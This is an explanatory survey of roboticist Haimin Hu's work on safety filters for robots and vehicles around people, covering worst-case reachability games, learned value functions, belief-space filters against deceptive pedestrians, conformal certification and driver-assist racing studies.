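# Haimin Hu's research on human-centered safety for robots and AI

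## Hu's research question and the idea of a safety filter

Haimin Hu is a roboticist at Johns Hopkins University who studies how to keep robots safe around people whose intentions the robots do not know. The robots include self-driving cars, drones and four-legged machines. Hu combines control engineering and machine learning with game theory, the mathematics of decision-makers whose choices affect one another. Hu has also co-authored a study of safety filters for racing drivers and work on training language-model assistants with feedback people give after seeing a simulated outcome.

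Hu earned an undergraduate degree from ShanghaiTech University in 2018, a master's from the University of Pennsylvania in 2020 and a doctorate from Princeton in 2025, according to AIhub's *Interview with Haimin Hu* (2025). Hu's doctoral adviser was Jaime Fernández Fisac, who heads Princeton's Safe Robotics Laboratory. It is less clear when Hu moved to Johns Hopkins. An undated page from a Penn laboratory, xLAB's *Haimin Hu*, still describes Hu as a postdoctoral researcher there and an "incoming" assistant professor at Johns Hopkins. But *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) lists only the Johns Hopkins computer science department as Hu's affiliation, so the Penn page is probably out of date. A profile on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Haimin Hu*, links to a team page of the Alliance AI Lab on that department's site.

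### The fallen cyclist

In a short statement of research aims, *From Gambits to Assurances* (2025), Hu asks whether it is enough for an autonomous vehicle to avoid hitting a fallen cyclist 99.9% of the time. Hu also asks what that figure is worth if the vehicle achieves it only by always stopping and waiting for the person to move out of the way.

The first complaint is that a 99.9% success rate still means one failure in a thousand encounters, and an engineer can't tell from the number alone which encounters go wrong or whether the next city has more of them. The second is that the rate doesn't account for lost performance. A car that stops whenever a person is in view will score very well but make little progress.

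Hu's answer has two parts. First, the robot should carry a firm safety guarantee that is meant to hold within stated limits, which engineers call the operational design domain. These limits might cover how fast a person can move or how hard the wind can push. Second, the robot should learn about the person while it runs, because much of its wasted effort comes from not knowing, for example, whether another driver wants to merge or stay in the lane. Hu wants the guarantees to supplement statistical testing. In the interview with AIhub, Hu says the guarantees should be as well established as those for bridges, power plants and elevators.

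The comparison with bridges is useful but limited. An engineer can weigh trucks and measure wind, and neither reacts to the bridge, but people react to robots. Somebody has to choose the limit on what the person might do, and the guarantee no longer applies if a real person exceeds it. A guarantee also doesn't settle the second half of Hu's question, since a car that never leaves the garage satisfies any guarantee against collisions. Run-time learning therefore matters as much to the program as the guarantee.

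### Margin, value and filter

Hu's designs separate the robot's task from its safety. The *task policy* is the rule the robot follows to pursue its goal, such as a planner that drives a car to its destination. A *safety filter* monitors the actions the task policy proposes and changes any that would lead to a failure. Engineers can then replace the task policy without redoing the safety analysis.

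A safety filter has to look ahead. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) explains that an action that breaks no rule when it is taken can still put a system in a state where failure is unavoidable. For example, a car moving at 10 m/s, 3 m from a pedestrian and with no room to swerve, has not hit anyone yet, but braking can no longer prevent the collision.

Let x stand for all the positions and speeds that matter in a situation. The *safety margin* g(x) measures how far x is from failure, for instance as the clearance in meters between a car and a person. The *failure set* contains the situations that must never occur, which are those where g(x) is below zero. The *safety value function* V(x) is the smallest margin that will occur from x onward if the robot acts to keep that margin as large as possible and the other agent acts to make it as small as possible. The *safe set* contains every situation where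 V(x) is zero or more, so from any of them the robot can avoid failure whatever the other agent does.

Hu computes V from an equation that goes back to Rufus Isaacs, who worked on games of this kind at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s:

$$V(x) = \min\Big\{\, g(x),\ \max_{\text{robot's action}}\ \min_{\text{person's action}} V(\text{next } x) \Big\}$$

In words, the value of a situation is the smaller of two numbers: the current margin, and the value of the next situation after the robot has picked its best action and the person has picked the reply that is worst for safety. The outer minimum makes the value reflect the worst moment of the encounter, since a comfortable gap later does not cancel a collision now. The max comes before the min because the robot commits first and the person responds with full knowledge of that choice, which gives the person the advantage.

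V appears on both sides of the equation, so a computer solves it by repetition. It starts with V equal to g everywhere, which covers only the present moment, and repeatedly applies the right-hand side. Each pass extends V one time step further into the future. When the values stop changing, V accounts for the whole future.

Once V is known, the filter is simple. The version Hu uses allows the task policy's action if the value of the resulting situation stays above a small threshold, and otherwise substitutes the most protective action. Other designs blend the two actions, so that the robot slows down gradually as it nears the edge of the safe set.

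### The price of assuming the worst

Designers assume a worst-case person in order to cover everyone at once, not because they expect pedestrians to try to get hit. If the robot can avoid failure against the most harmful behavior within the stated limits, it can also avoid failure against a distracted walker or a child chasing a ball, provided they stay within those limits. The designer never has to estimate how likely each of these cases is. This is an advantage when the robot cannot tell what people intend, because any such estimate could be wrong.

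The cost is caution. The imaginary opponent is ready to lunge at the car at every instant, and real people almost never do.

An invented example gives a sense of scale. A car travels at 10 m/s straight towards a person, cannot swerve, and brakes at 5 m/s². It stops after 2 seconds and covers 10 m on the way, so it needs a gap of 10 m if the person stands still. If the person may approach at up to 2 m/s, those 2 seconds add 4 m and the car needs 14 m. If the person may approach at 8 m/s, they add 16 m and the car needs 26 m. (Somebody who walks into a car that has already stopped does not count as a failure here. Otherwise no gap would be enough.)

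If the car is 20 m from the person and the margin is the gap in meters, the margin is 20 whatever the person does next. The value V is 10 if the person stands still, 6 under the 2 m/s limit, and −6 under the 8 m/s limit. A filter built for 8 m/s would have had to start braking 6 m earlier. That filter would have to slow the car to about 6.3 m/s before letting it come within 14 m of the person, even if the person is only walking slowly.

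The two speeds are the limits that Hu sets for a pedestrian and a Segway rider in a simulated road crossing, where the vehicle does not know which of the two it is facing. An ordinary filter has to allow for the rider throughout because it treats the robot's uncertainty as fixed, even though a second of watching might resolve it. Engineers call such a filter *conservative* because it forbids much that would have been safe, and they call a filter that forbids little *permissive*. In the example, telling the pedestrian from the rider gains the vehicle 12 m of road. That gain is the motive for belief-space safety filters, which account jointly for physical positions and the robot's changing belief.

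The task policy also causes some of the waste. Hu points out that a planner driven only by its goal may repeatedly trigger the filter, and each override causes a delay. One of Hu's remedies keeps the filter just as strict but uses a task policy that predicts a range of ways the encounter could go and steers early to avoid a late, clumsy intervention.

### When the exact answer is out of reach

The repetition described above works on a grid. The computer cuts each variable in x into steps and stores a value of V for every combination. With 100 steps per variable, two variables need 10,000 entries and six need a trillion. *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) puts the practical limit at five or six variables, and Hu puts it at seven. The simulated road crossing uses five variables for the car and two for the person, so one car and one pedestrian are enough to reach seven.

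Neural networks can get around this limit. Engineers train a network to estimate V instead of storing its value at every grid point, usually by having software play the safety game against itself in simulation. A controller network chooses the robot's actions, and a second network produces the disturbance, which represents the hostile person or the shove from outside. A third network, the critic, estimates V. Such systems handle tens of variables, and Hu reports an approximate analysis with 200.

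These filters lose the guarantee because V is now an estimate. If the estimate is slightly too high in some part of the space, the filter will allow an action that leads to a crash. Hu says that these filters "do not come with any safety guarantees" on the system as it actually runs. They can also learn a safe set much smaller than the true one. Training may never converge, since each network improves against versions of the other two that have changed by the next round.

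*MAGICS*, on which Justin Wang and Hu are equal first authors, is about this last problem. The method makes two changes to the usual training. The disturbance network learns at a faster rate than the controller, so that it stays close to its best reply while the controller moves. This matches the equation for V, in which the opponent answers last. The critic learns slowest of all, and its updates include a correction for how the two players will react:

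$$D_\omega L = \nabla_\omega L - h_1^\top H^{-1} h_2$$

Here L is the critic's error and ω its adjustable parameters. The first term is the ordinary training step, which treats the players as fixed, and the second corrects for that assumption. H collects the second derivatives of the players' objective, h₁ measures how a change in the critic shifts their incentives, and h₂ measures how the critic's error changes when the players change.

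Wang and colleagues prove that training then converges to an equilibrium, a point where neither player can gain by making a small change alone. The proof applies only if training starts close enough to such a point and the disturbance learns sufficiently faster than the controller. Nobody can tell in advance whether a random starting point is close enough. The proof also puts no bound on the error in V, so a network that has converged can still be wrong about a particular situation.

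In simulation, MAGICS outperformed conventional training, but the margin depended a lot on the underlying learning algorithm. In one test, a controller had to make a simulated two-legged runner go as fast as possible while an adversary applied torques to the runner's feet. With an older algorithm, the MAGICS controller earned an average reward of 972 against the adversary trained by MAGICS, while the conventionally trained controller earned 361 against the same adversary. With a stronger algorithm, which the safety version of MAGICS uses, the figures were 1,444 and 990. On a pendulum task with the stronger algorithm, the MAGICS controller won 66.5% of its games against the MAGICS adversary, and the conventional one won 61.25%. Computing the correction term in full with the stronger algorithm makes a training step about 10.5 times as computationally demanding as an ordinary one, but an approximation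 reduces this to 1.8 times.

The hardware test used a Unitree Go-2, a walking robot about the size of a dog, whose motion takes 36 variables to describe. The team trained two controllers in simulation, one with MAGICS and one with ISAACS, an earlier method from the same Princeton group. They trained each for 1.5 million steps, with sideways tugs of up to 50 newtons, and then placed it inside a safety filter meant to stop the robot from falling. A person pulled on the real robot from different angles. With the MAGICS controller, the robot stayed up for the full 25 seconds under pulls that peaked above 120 newtons. With the ISAACS controller, it fell under pulls that peaked below 120 newtons.

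This is a good result for a problem that no grid could handle, but it is more a demonstration than a measurement. A person applied the pulls by hand, so the two controllers did not face identical forces, and Wang and colleagues give no failure rate over repeated trials. The robot stayed upright at a peak of 120 newtons, but that was more than twice the force used in training, so nothing Hu would call a guarantee covered it.

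Hu has also tried checking an untrusted network while the robot runs. A method from 2020 quickly computes an outer boundary around every state the robot could reach under its neural controller. If the whole region stays clear of the failure set, the robot is safe for the period the computation covers, however badly the network was trained. The boundary is an overestimate, so this method is also somewhat overcautious.

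### Games without a worst-case opponent

In other work Hu models agents that pursue their own goals and mean no harm. *Who Plays First?* (Hu, Dragotto and colleagues, 2024) deals with the order in which a group of robots should commit to their plans when each has to avoid those that chose before it. Ten robots allow 3.6 million orders. The team's algorithm, Branch and Play, builds an order one robot at a time and discards a partial order and all its completions once its cost exceeds that of the best complete plan so far. In simulated air traffic with six aircraft on collision courses, the last one arrived after 22 seconds on average, against 32 under a first-come-first-served rule. Hu puts the speed-up over trying every order at about 5,000 times, but in the worst case the search still has to go through all of them. Human drivers often do not do what a game solver predicts, so Lidard, Hu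 and colleagues (2024), in *Blending Data-Driven Priors in Dynamic Games*, add a penalty to each driver's cost that grows as the planned behavior departs from a model learned from recorded driving. When the penalty's weight is zero, the planner returns the pure game solution, and as the weight grows it increasingly imitates the recorded drivers. The planner updates ten times a second with about four vehicles in close traffic. Neither method protects against a worst-case opponent by itself, and in the air-traffic simulations the team ran a safety filter on top of each aircraft's planner.

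## Safety while the robot is still learning about the person

Hu first tackled the late, abrupt interventions of a worst-case filter, by changing the planner and leaving the filter alone.

### Planning around the filter

*SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021) presents a planner that predicts when its safety filter will step in. The planner builds a tree of at most 70 future situations, with branches for the different things another driver might do. Along each branch, it updates its estimate of what the driver wants and marks where the filter would take over. It then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, including the cost of emergency maneuvers.

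The team tested SHARP in simulated highway and intersection driving. Each test used 50 recorded human drives from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. All the planners used the same safety filter, so the tests compared their efficiency, not their safety. SHARP did at least 16% better on average than a comparable planner that did not anticipate the filter. SHARP assumes that drivers will not react to the robot, and recorded drivers cannot. It still performed better in 50 further runs with simulated drivers who did react.

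People's reactions can also be useful because they reveal intentions. In *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, Hu and Fisac (2022) applied dual control, an idea from 1960s control theory that accounts for how an action both moves the car and changes what the robot will know later. Some earlier methods gave the robot a bonus for gaining information, which an engineer had to tune. Hu and Fisac's robot instead plans over its own future beliefs without a bonus, so it probes the other driver only when what it learns is likely to help more than the probing hurts.

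In one simulated overtaking run, the car approached along the middle of the road, which helped it infer which lane the other driver preferred. In another, it passed the other car in 6 seconds, while a planner that learned only passively stayed stuck behind for the full 10 seconds because it never detected that the driver was willing to make room. The planner does not guarantee safety, because it penalizes collisions heavily but does not forbid them. Hu and Fisac say only that the collision rate stayed below 15% in even the least cautious version. Each planning step also took 0.478 seconds on average, more than twice the simulation's 0.2-second time step. In *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Safe and Efficient Interaction Planning* (2023), Hu, Isele and colleagues later combined dual control with SHARP and tested the result on one-tenth-scale cars.

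### The Deception Game

In SHARP, the planner learns about the driver but the filter does not. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) moved the learning into the filter. Hu and Zixu Zhang are equal first authors. The paper's main example is the road crossing with the pedestrian or Segway rider.

A *type* is a hidden fact about the other agent, in this case whether it is a pedestrian or a rider. The designer lists the actions each type can take. A pedestrian can cross at up to 2 m/s in either direction, while a rider can reach 8 m/s but can move in only one direction in this simulation.

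The robot's *belief* b is the set of probabilities it currently gives to the types. It updates them with Bayes' rule after each observation:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\text{type}) \;\propto\; P(\text{observed action} \mid \text{type}) \times b(\text{type})$$

Suppose the robot initially assigns a 50% probability to each type, pedestrian or rider. It then observes a slow stroll, which is three times as likely from a pedestrian as from a rider. The probability it assigns to "rider" falls to 25%, and a second such observation lowers it to 10%.

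The filter works on a joint state z, which combines the physical situation x with the robot's belief b. Two encounters with the same positions and speeds have different joint states if the robot is sure of the person's type in one and unsure in the other.

The designer also chooses a threshold, for example 0.2. While the belief in a type is below the threshold, the filter sets that type aside and ignores actions that only that type could take. If the belief recovers, the type counts again at once. The safety value then comes from the same kind of game as before, played over the joint state:

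$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\, g(x),\ \max_{\text{robot's action}}\ \min_{\substack{\text{person's action,}\\ \text{given belief } b}} V(\text{next } z) \Big\}$$

The person's options now depend on the robot's belief, and the next situation includes the next belief. The robot can therefore count on knowing more a second from now, and it also has to allow for a set-aside type coming back. (The 2023 version adds a term for reaching a destination.)

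The imaginary opponent can now do harm by controlling what the robot learns. As long as both types stay above the threshold, the opponent can use the actions of both and choose the more dangerous one later. Revealing a type removes that choice, so the opponent does best by keeping the robot unsure. The robot judges an action by how close it is to the middle of each type's range, which is 0 m/s for the pedestrian and 4 m/s for the rider. A steady 2 m/s in the rider's direction is midway between the two, so the robot learns little or nothing from it. In simulation, an opponent trained to play this game alternated between pedestrian-like and rider-like movements, which kept the robot's belief close to evenly split between the two types.

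The robot can respond by acting to provoke a reaction that reveals what kind of opponent it faces. In one run, the car deliberately turned left, and the opponent moved to block it. To do so, the opponent had to cross in the direction no rider can take, which showed that it was a pedestrian. The car then turned right and passed safely in front.

In the earlier braking example, with the car at 10 m/s, the required gap drops from 26 m to 14 m once the belief in "rider" falls below 0.2.

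This is safe only under what Hu and colleagues call the *inference hypothesis*, that the person never takes an action that only types below the threshold could explain. Suppose a rider moves at walking pace until the car is 14 m away and then lunges at 8 m/s. The car brakes immediately, but the two meet after about 0.9 seconds, with the car still moving at 5.6 m/s. The robot corrects its belief too late to prevent the collision. The game protects against an opponent who keeps the robot unsure, but not against one who has fooled it completely. Setting the threshold to zero removes the need for the hypothesis, but then the filter never ignores any type and is a worst-case filter again.

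### What the simulations found

The cleanest test used a simplified crossing with five variables, few enough to solve accurately on a grid. Hu and colleagues ran 1,000 trials with random starting positions, initial beliefs and types. They compared the Deception Game with a policy that assumes the most likely type is correct, a worst-case policy that always guards against every type, and contingency planning, which permanently discards unlikely types and guards against the rest. In a second round, the opponent could violate the hypothesis by acting as a type the robot gave as little as 5% probability.

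| Policy | Failures, hypothesis holds | Mean time | Failures, hypothesis broken | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the likeliest type | 11% | 4.49 s | 16.4% | 4.54 s |
| Contingency planning | 3.1% | 5.2 s | 3.7% | 5.13 s |
| Worst case | 0% | 6.27 s | 0% | 6.26 s |
| Deception Game | 0% | 4.73 s | 3.3% | 4.81 s |

When the hypothesis held, the Deception Game was as safe as the worst-case policy and avoided about 87% of the delay that policy added compared with trusting the most likely type. When the opponent violated the hypothesis, the Deception Game failed about as often as contingency planning (33 trials versus 37), while the worst-case policy still never failed.

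The full crossing has 18 variables: seven for the physical situation, two for the belief about the person's type and nine for the belief about where the person is heading. That is too many for a grid, so the team trained neural networks to approximate each policy. They ran another 1,000 trials against each of four opponents, with these failure rates:

| Opponent | Likeliest type | Contingency | Worst case | Deception Game |
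|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, within the hypothesis | 40.7% | 31.2% | 22.3% | 5.7% |
| Deceptive, free to break the hypothesis | 62.5% | 51.3% | 8.1% | 36.4% |
| Hostile, ignoring the robot's belief | 5.2% | 1.5% | 7.4% | 1% |
| Walking to a goal, with some randomness | 10.3% | 6% | 5.2% | 0.5% |

Hu later cites results that match the top row, with 94.3% of trials safe under the belief-space filter and 77.7% under a filter that uses only information about the physical situation. The task completion rates are 99.8% and 37.6%, but they seem to count only time-outs as incomplete. If crashes also count as incomplete, as they did in 2023, the rates are 94.1% and 15.4%.

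The comparison slightly overstates the belief-space filter's advantage. A true worst-case filter never fails from a start inside its safe set, so the worst-case policy's 22.3% failure rate mostly reflects a poor neural approximation, or starts from which no policy could have escaped. The grid test is better evidence about the idea, and both policies had no failures there while the hypothesis held. The 18-variable test shows how much depends on the hypothesis. When it did not hold, the Deception Game failed more than four times as often as the worst-case policy. Against the opponent that most resembles an ordinary person, though, the Deception Game failed least often.

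In one run, the filter showed that it can recover from a wrong initial belief. The robot initially assigned a 92% probability to the person not crossing and 1% to every other destination, below the 5% threshold. The person crossed anyway, then abruptly turned back towards a destination that the filter had set aside. The robot updated its belief in time, and the car passed safely. In the same scenario, the likeliest-type and contingency policies crashed, and the worst-case policy stopped the car and ran out of time. This was a single run, so the 36.4% failure rate is a better guide to what usually happens when a deceptive opponent violates the hypothesis.

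The largest experiment had 200 variables. At an intersection taken from the Waymo data, the robot used Motion Transformer, a large neural network trained on recorded traffic, to predict an oncoming car's motion. The network outputs 64 possible paths, and the team described each by a probability and two numbers for the driver's action. The belief therefore has 192 variables, and the other eight describe the two cars. The belief changes because the network's predictions change, without an explicit Bayes' rule.

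The trained opponent learned to exploit this through small departures from the expected driving, which quickly and dramatically shifted the predictions. A planner that kept replanning from the latest predictions failed every test against this opponent. The worst-case policy got through in one example but swerved off the road in two others, while the Deception Game car got through all three. With an ordinary recorded driver, all three policies crossed safely. The experiment shows that the method can run on top of a modern predictor, but it covers only one intersection, and Hu and colleagues give no failure rate for it.

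### Noticing that the model is wrong

The inference hypothesis has no built-in fallback for a person who fits none of the robot's expectations. A method from Berkeley, developed without Hu, has one. In *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021) had the robot infer whether another driver is leading or following, and how well the driver fits the model. When the fit is good, the filter ignores actions that are very unlikely under the model. When the driver does something surprising, confidence in the model falls, more actions become plausible, and the filter guards against those too. In the extreme case, it returns to guarding against everything the other car can physically do.

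In a simulated roundabout with drivers who followed the model, this reduced the filter's override rate from 23.3 to 4.7. With a distracted driver who ignored the robot, the rate was 41.7, almost the same as the worst-case filter's 42.1. There were no collisions with either filter. When the team removed only the confidence estimate, 25% of encounters with the distracted driver ended in a collision. But each main test had only 20 encounters, so even with no collisions, the true collision rate could still be more than 10%.

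The filter adjusts to what the robot knows now, but unlike the Deception Game, its safety analysis does not account for what the robot will learn next. A driver who behaves predictably and then lunges is a problem for both methods, because the robot's confidence also drops only after the surprise. The advantage of Tian and colleagues' approach is that the robot becomes more cautious when its model fits the driver badly, even if nobody listed the driver's true type.

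### Certifying the filter by counting failures

Hu returned to the problem in June 2026 in the single-author paper *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*. Hu accepts that the inference will sometimes fail and that the neural filter will contain errors, and measures how often the two together lead to a crash. To do this, Hu uses conformal prediction, which turns a finite set of test results into a limit on future errors. This method builds on an earlier procedure by Albert Lin and Somil Bansal for filters without beliefs.

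The procedure begins with a trained filter, a fixed task policy and a fixed opponent. Hu draws N random starting states, each including a belief, from the region where the network's estimate of V is above a chosen level. A computer simulates each encounter for 10 seconds and records the smallest safety margin. If k of the runs end in failure, Hu looks for the smallest failure rate ε that satisfies

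$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i}\, \epsilon^i (1-\epsilon)^{N-i} \;\le\; \beta$$

The left side is the probability of seeing k failures or fewer if the true failure rate were ε. Hu sets β to one in 100,000, so a true rate higher than ε would almost never produce this few failures. Hu can therefore certify that the rate is at most ε.

With the safe-set level at 0.1, the filter failed in 438 of 20,000 runs, or 2.19%, slightly below the certified failure rate of 2.66%. Most of these failures occurred when the robot's inference went wrong. That happened in 475 runs, of which 338 (about 71%) ended in failure. Among the other 19,525 runs, there were only 100 failures (about 0.5%).

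The usual remedy is to raise the safe-set level. Raising it to 0.7 increases certified safety to 98.7%, but shrinks the safe set everywhere, even where the inference works well. Hu instead removes the starting states where the inference is likely to fail. A separate classifier, trained on a million simulated starting states, predicts whether the person will stay within the actions the filter accounts for. The *trusted inference region* contains the starting states that pass both this check and the safe-set check.

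Hu counted 107 failures in 20,000 runs inside that region, which gives a certified failure rate of 0.79%, down from 2.66% at the same safe-set level. Inference had gone wrong in 101 of those failures, so most of the remaining risk comes from cases the classifier missed. On separate test data, the classifier rejected 4.67% of starts. A filter certified in the ordinary way had to reject a much larger share to reach the same level of safety.

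This guarantee is more honest than one that depends on the inference hypothesis, but it is weaker because it is only a success rate. That rate is also lower than the 99.9% that Hu questioned in the example of the fallen cyclist, although this test is harder because the opponent is trying to cause a crash.

All the evidence comes from simulation, and the certificate covers only the one opponent policy that Hu used. Hu argues that a less aggressive opponent should cause no more failures, and usually fewer. The 2023 results support this for ordinary walkers. But in the same experiments, letting the deceptive opponent break the hypothesis raised the failure rate from 5.7% to 36.4%, so a certificate for one adversary is weak evidence of safety against another.

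Hu also assumes that the actions of the robot and the person do not change the overall pattern of encounters. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the research, in which the robot acts partly to get people to reveal information about themselves. Hu acknowledges that the guarantee may fail when the filter strongly affects how people behave, and points to newer forms of conformal prediction that try to account for this.

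The certificate does not cover starts outside the trusted region. For those, Hu suggests either switching to a more cautious filter that is certified for that situation or, in a car with driver assistance, handing control back to the driver. The driver would take over in the encounters where the robot is most likely to misread the other person.

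## Safety filters for a person who stays in control

In the work described so far, the person was another road user whom the robot had to avoid. In a car with driver assistance, the person drives, so the filter checks their steering and pedal inputs instead of a task policy's outputs.

The filters in Hu's earlier work are last-resort filters, which step in only at the edge of the safe set. This is technically sound, because a safe action is still available there, and it is as permissive as a filter can be. But very few safe actions remain at the edge, and they tend to be extreme. In the earlier braking example, with a person who stands still, a last-resort filter does nothing until the gap is 10 m and then brakes as hard as the car can. A driver who was about to brake anyway gets no warning. In *AI Co-Drivers Shouldn't Drive You Off the Track*, an account for Princeton's AI Lab, d'Oleire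 Uquillas writes that the correction can feel like a takeover.

### Limiting how fast the margin can shrink

Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, propose a human-centered safety filter that starts earlier and changes less. Hu is third of eleven authors, several of them from the Toyota Research Institute. The filter uses a function Q(x,u), the smallest safety margin that will occur if the car takes action u now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The safety value V(x) is the Q of the best available action. At each moment, the filter picks the action closest to the driver's own that satisfies

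$$Q(x,u) \;\ge\; \gamma\, V(x)$$

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses.

Suppose V is 2 and γ is 0.9. The action must have a Q of at least 1.8, so the driver can give up at most a tenth of the available margin in one step. If the driver's input has a Q of 1.5, the filter has to change it. If Q rises evenly between that input and the safest action, the filter moves the input 60% of the way towards the safest action. A last-resort filter would leave the input alone, since 1.5 is well above zero.

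A driver who uses the full allowance at every step reduces the margin from 2 to 1.8, then to 1.62, and to about 0.7 after ten steps, so the car can get very close to the edge, but only gradually. Raising γ makes the ride smoother but gives the driver less freedom, and at γ = 1 the filter allows only the safest action. Lowering γ lets the margin fall faster, and at γ = 0 the filter intervenes only when a last-resort filter would. The team used γ = 0.7 in its user study, which would let the input scoring 1.5 through unchanged.

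Engineers call a rule of this kind a control barrier function. The usual version needs equations for the car's motion to predict where each candidate action would take the car. Q already takes the action as an input, so the filter can compare actions by their scores without predicting the next state. The team trained a neural network to estimate Q by trial and error in Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator, without using the simulator's internal equations.

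If Q is correct, then inside the safe set the filter always has an allowed action, and the margin never drops below zero. As with the neural filters described earlier, this guarantee depends on the learned function being valid, which nobody has proved. According to an appendix to *Safety with Agency*, relying on the learned Q alone gave unsatisfactory safety, so the team searched only along the line between the driver's action and the fallback action. This is probably because a wider search finds actions that the network rates as safer than they are. But the restricted search may miss a safe action closer to what the driver wanted.

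*Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* (Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues, 2025), from Aalto University, makes the opposite trade-off. Its controller also picks the input closest to the user's, but it computes a safe set in advance and keeps the next state inside that set under any disturbance up to a stated size. This gives a strict guarantee, but only for systems that a linear model describes, which rules out a race car at the limit of its tires. In a simulated task with 66 participants, the assistance improved performance, trust and perceived control.

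### The racing study

The test of the human-centered filter involved 83 people in the racing simulator, split into groups of 29, 29 and 25. One group drove with the new filter, one with a last-resort filter and one with no help. Each person drove three sessions, of 5, 10 and 5 minutes.

The new filter intervened more often than the last-resort filter (30.3% of the time against 19.7%), but it changed the driver's input less on average (0.184 against 0.305). If both averages cover only the moments when a filter was acting, multiplying them by the intervention rates gives 0.056 for the new filter and 0.060 for the last-resort filter. In that case, the two filters made nearly the same total correction, but the new one spread it over more of the drive.

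Drivers with the new filter had almost no failures, clearly fewer than drivers without help and no more than drivers with the last-resort filter. They reported higher satisfaction than both other groups. Compared with the last-resort group, they also reported feeling more in control, and they drove more smoothly. The differences in collisions and lap times were not statistically significant, so it's unclear whether the filter makes people faster or less likely to hit something.

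The paper also concludes that the filter did not reduce agency or comfort compared with no help. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the improvement over the last-resort filter, because a study with groups of this size would reliably detect only a fairly large loss. The study also does not show which part of the design helped, because the new filter both starts earlier and stays close to the driver's input, while the last-resort filter does neither. Testing a third filter that waited until the edge of safety and then chose the safe action closest to the driver's input would have separated the two effects.

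### Whether safety has to cost performance

In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), with Hu as third of four authors, prove that a safety filter need not make a software agent that learns by trial and error worse at its task. Many researchers assume that filters do make the systems they protect worse. The theorem assumes a perfect filter, one that prevents every failure and changes an action only when that action would leave the largest possible safe set. An agent that trains with this filter on, and keeps it on afterwards, can do as well in the long run as the best policy that never fails.

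A perfect filter leaves an already safe policy unchanged, so the agent can still follow any safe policy. Everything the agent does through the filter is also safe, so it cannot outperform the best safe policy. The best performance with the filter therefore equals that of the best safe policy. The proof also requires that training start inside the safe set and that the rules of the environment not change over time.

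The team tested this with a small simulated wheeled robot on two tasks, driving to a goal and circling quickly inside a walled area, with five training runs per method. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by an emergency stop, and allowed the action only if the robot could come to rest safely. There were no violations with this filter. Another filter relied on a learned value function and allowed some violations, though fewer than occurred with the two standard methods that had no filter. With either filter, the agents' final scores matched or beat those of the unfiltered methods.

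The theorem does not cover the racing filter. With γ at 0.7, that filter changes many actions that a perfect filter would allow, so it could slow a skilled driver even if its Q were exact. The theorem also describes the result of learning after unlimited practice, but the drivers had 20 minutes.

Another limit is that the theorem guarantees good results only while the filter stays on. An agent can reach the optimum while still proposing dangerous actions, because the filter corrects them and the agent incurs no penalty. This is harmless for a robot that always carries its filter, but a human driver who learned the same habit would be in danger in a car without one.

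### What closeness to the driver's input misses

*Safety with Agency* aims to preserve the driver's agency by keeping the executed action close to the driver's input. This closeness is easy to compute and relevant to agency. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) had 24 people guide a robot arm to objects with a joystick while software supplied a varying share of the command. More automation improved performance but lowered people's sense of agency. They propose the angle between the user's command and the executed one as a possible real-time measure of only one component of that sense.

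Their caution comes from the comparator model, a theory in cognitive science in which people feel in control when the outcome of an action matches what they expected. A mistaken driver's input may not produce the outcome they expect. Suppose a driver brakes too late for a corner but expects to make it. If a system leaves the input alone, it scores perfectly on closeness to that input, but the car leaves the track. Braking earlier would score worse but produce the result the driver wanted. The human-centered filter does brake in such a case because its rule puts safety first, but its measure of agency treats that help only as a loss. The questionnaire partly fills this gap, because drivers reported how much control they felt they had.

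Neither measure deals well with reliance, because a driver can feel fully in control and still be unable to manage without help. In *Proximal State Nudging*, Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) argue that people sharing control with a machine may not be able to tell their own inputs from its corrections, and so may credit themselves with a success that the machine produced. Three of the authors also worked on the racing filter, though Hu did not take part in this later study. The argument poses a problem for a gentle filter, because the small, early corrections that preserve the feeling of control are also the easiest to overlook, whereas an abrupt override at least makes it clear to the driver that something went wrong.

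*Safety with Agency* reports in an appendix a trend toward over-reliance in the third session, but it was not statistically significant. Drivers had spent only 15 minutes in the simulator by then, so the result is weak evidence about people who drive with such a filter every day.

### From protecting the driver to teaching

Hu has proposed adding an outer layer to the filter that would use visual highlights, vibrations or sounds to steer the person away from situations where the filter would have to override the controls. The filter would still override them as a last resort. The idea extends Hu's earlier work on planners that anticipate their own safety filter, but with a person in place of the planner. Hu gives the example of a person and a robot building something together, where stopping the robot mid-job can leave an uneven surface.

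A cue alerts the driver that a correction is needed without changing the driver's input, so the driver keeps full control. But the driver needs time to notice the cue and act on it, and may ignore it, so the inner layer is still needed.

In the longer term, Hu wants the person to improve as well. In the interview with AIhub, Hu traces this aim to *Future GPX Cyber Formula*, an anime series in which an AI co-pilot adapts to a racing driver and makes the driver better. Hu calls this human–AI co-evolution and lists it as a research topic for the Johns Hopkins laboratory.

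A study from June 2026 tests a version of the idea. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an AI coach for drone racing. Wei Wang led the work, and Hu was one of two joint senior advisers. The coach mixes the learner's command with an expert program's:

$$a = \lambda\, a_{\text{expert}} + (1-\lambda)\, a_{\text{learner}}$$

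The coach chooses λ from moment to moment, separately for each control, to maximize how well the learner would fly without the coach. Calculating this takes a lot of computation, so in training the coach earned a reward whenever a simulated learner's skill rose. The simulated learner could improve after a success or a failure, and the team assumed that beginners gain most from successes while better pilots learn more from mistakes. The coach's strategy of stepping back as skill grows therefore comes partly from this assumption, and only a test with people could show whether the strategy works.

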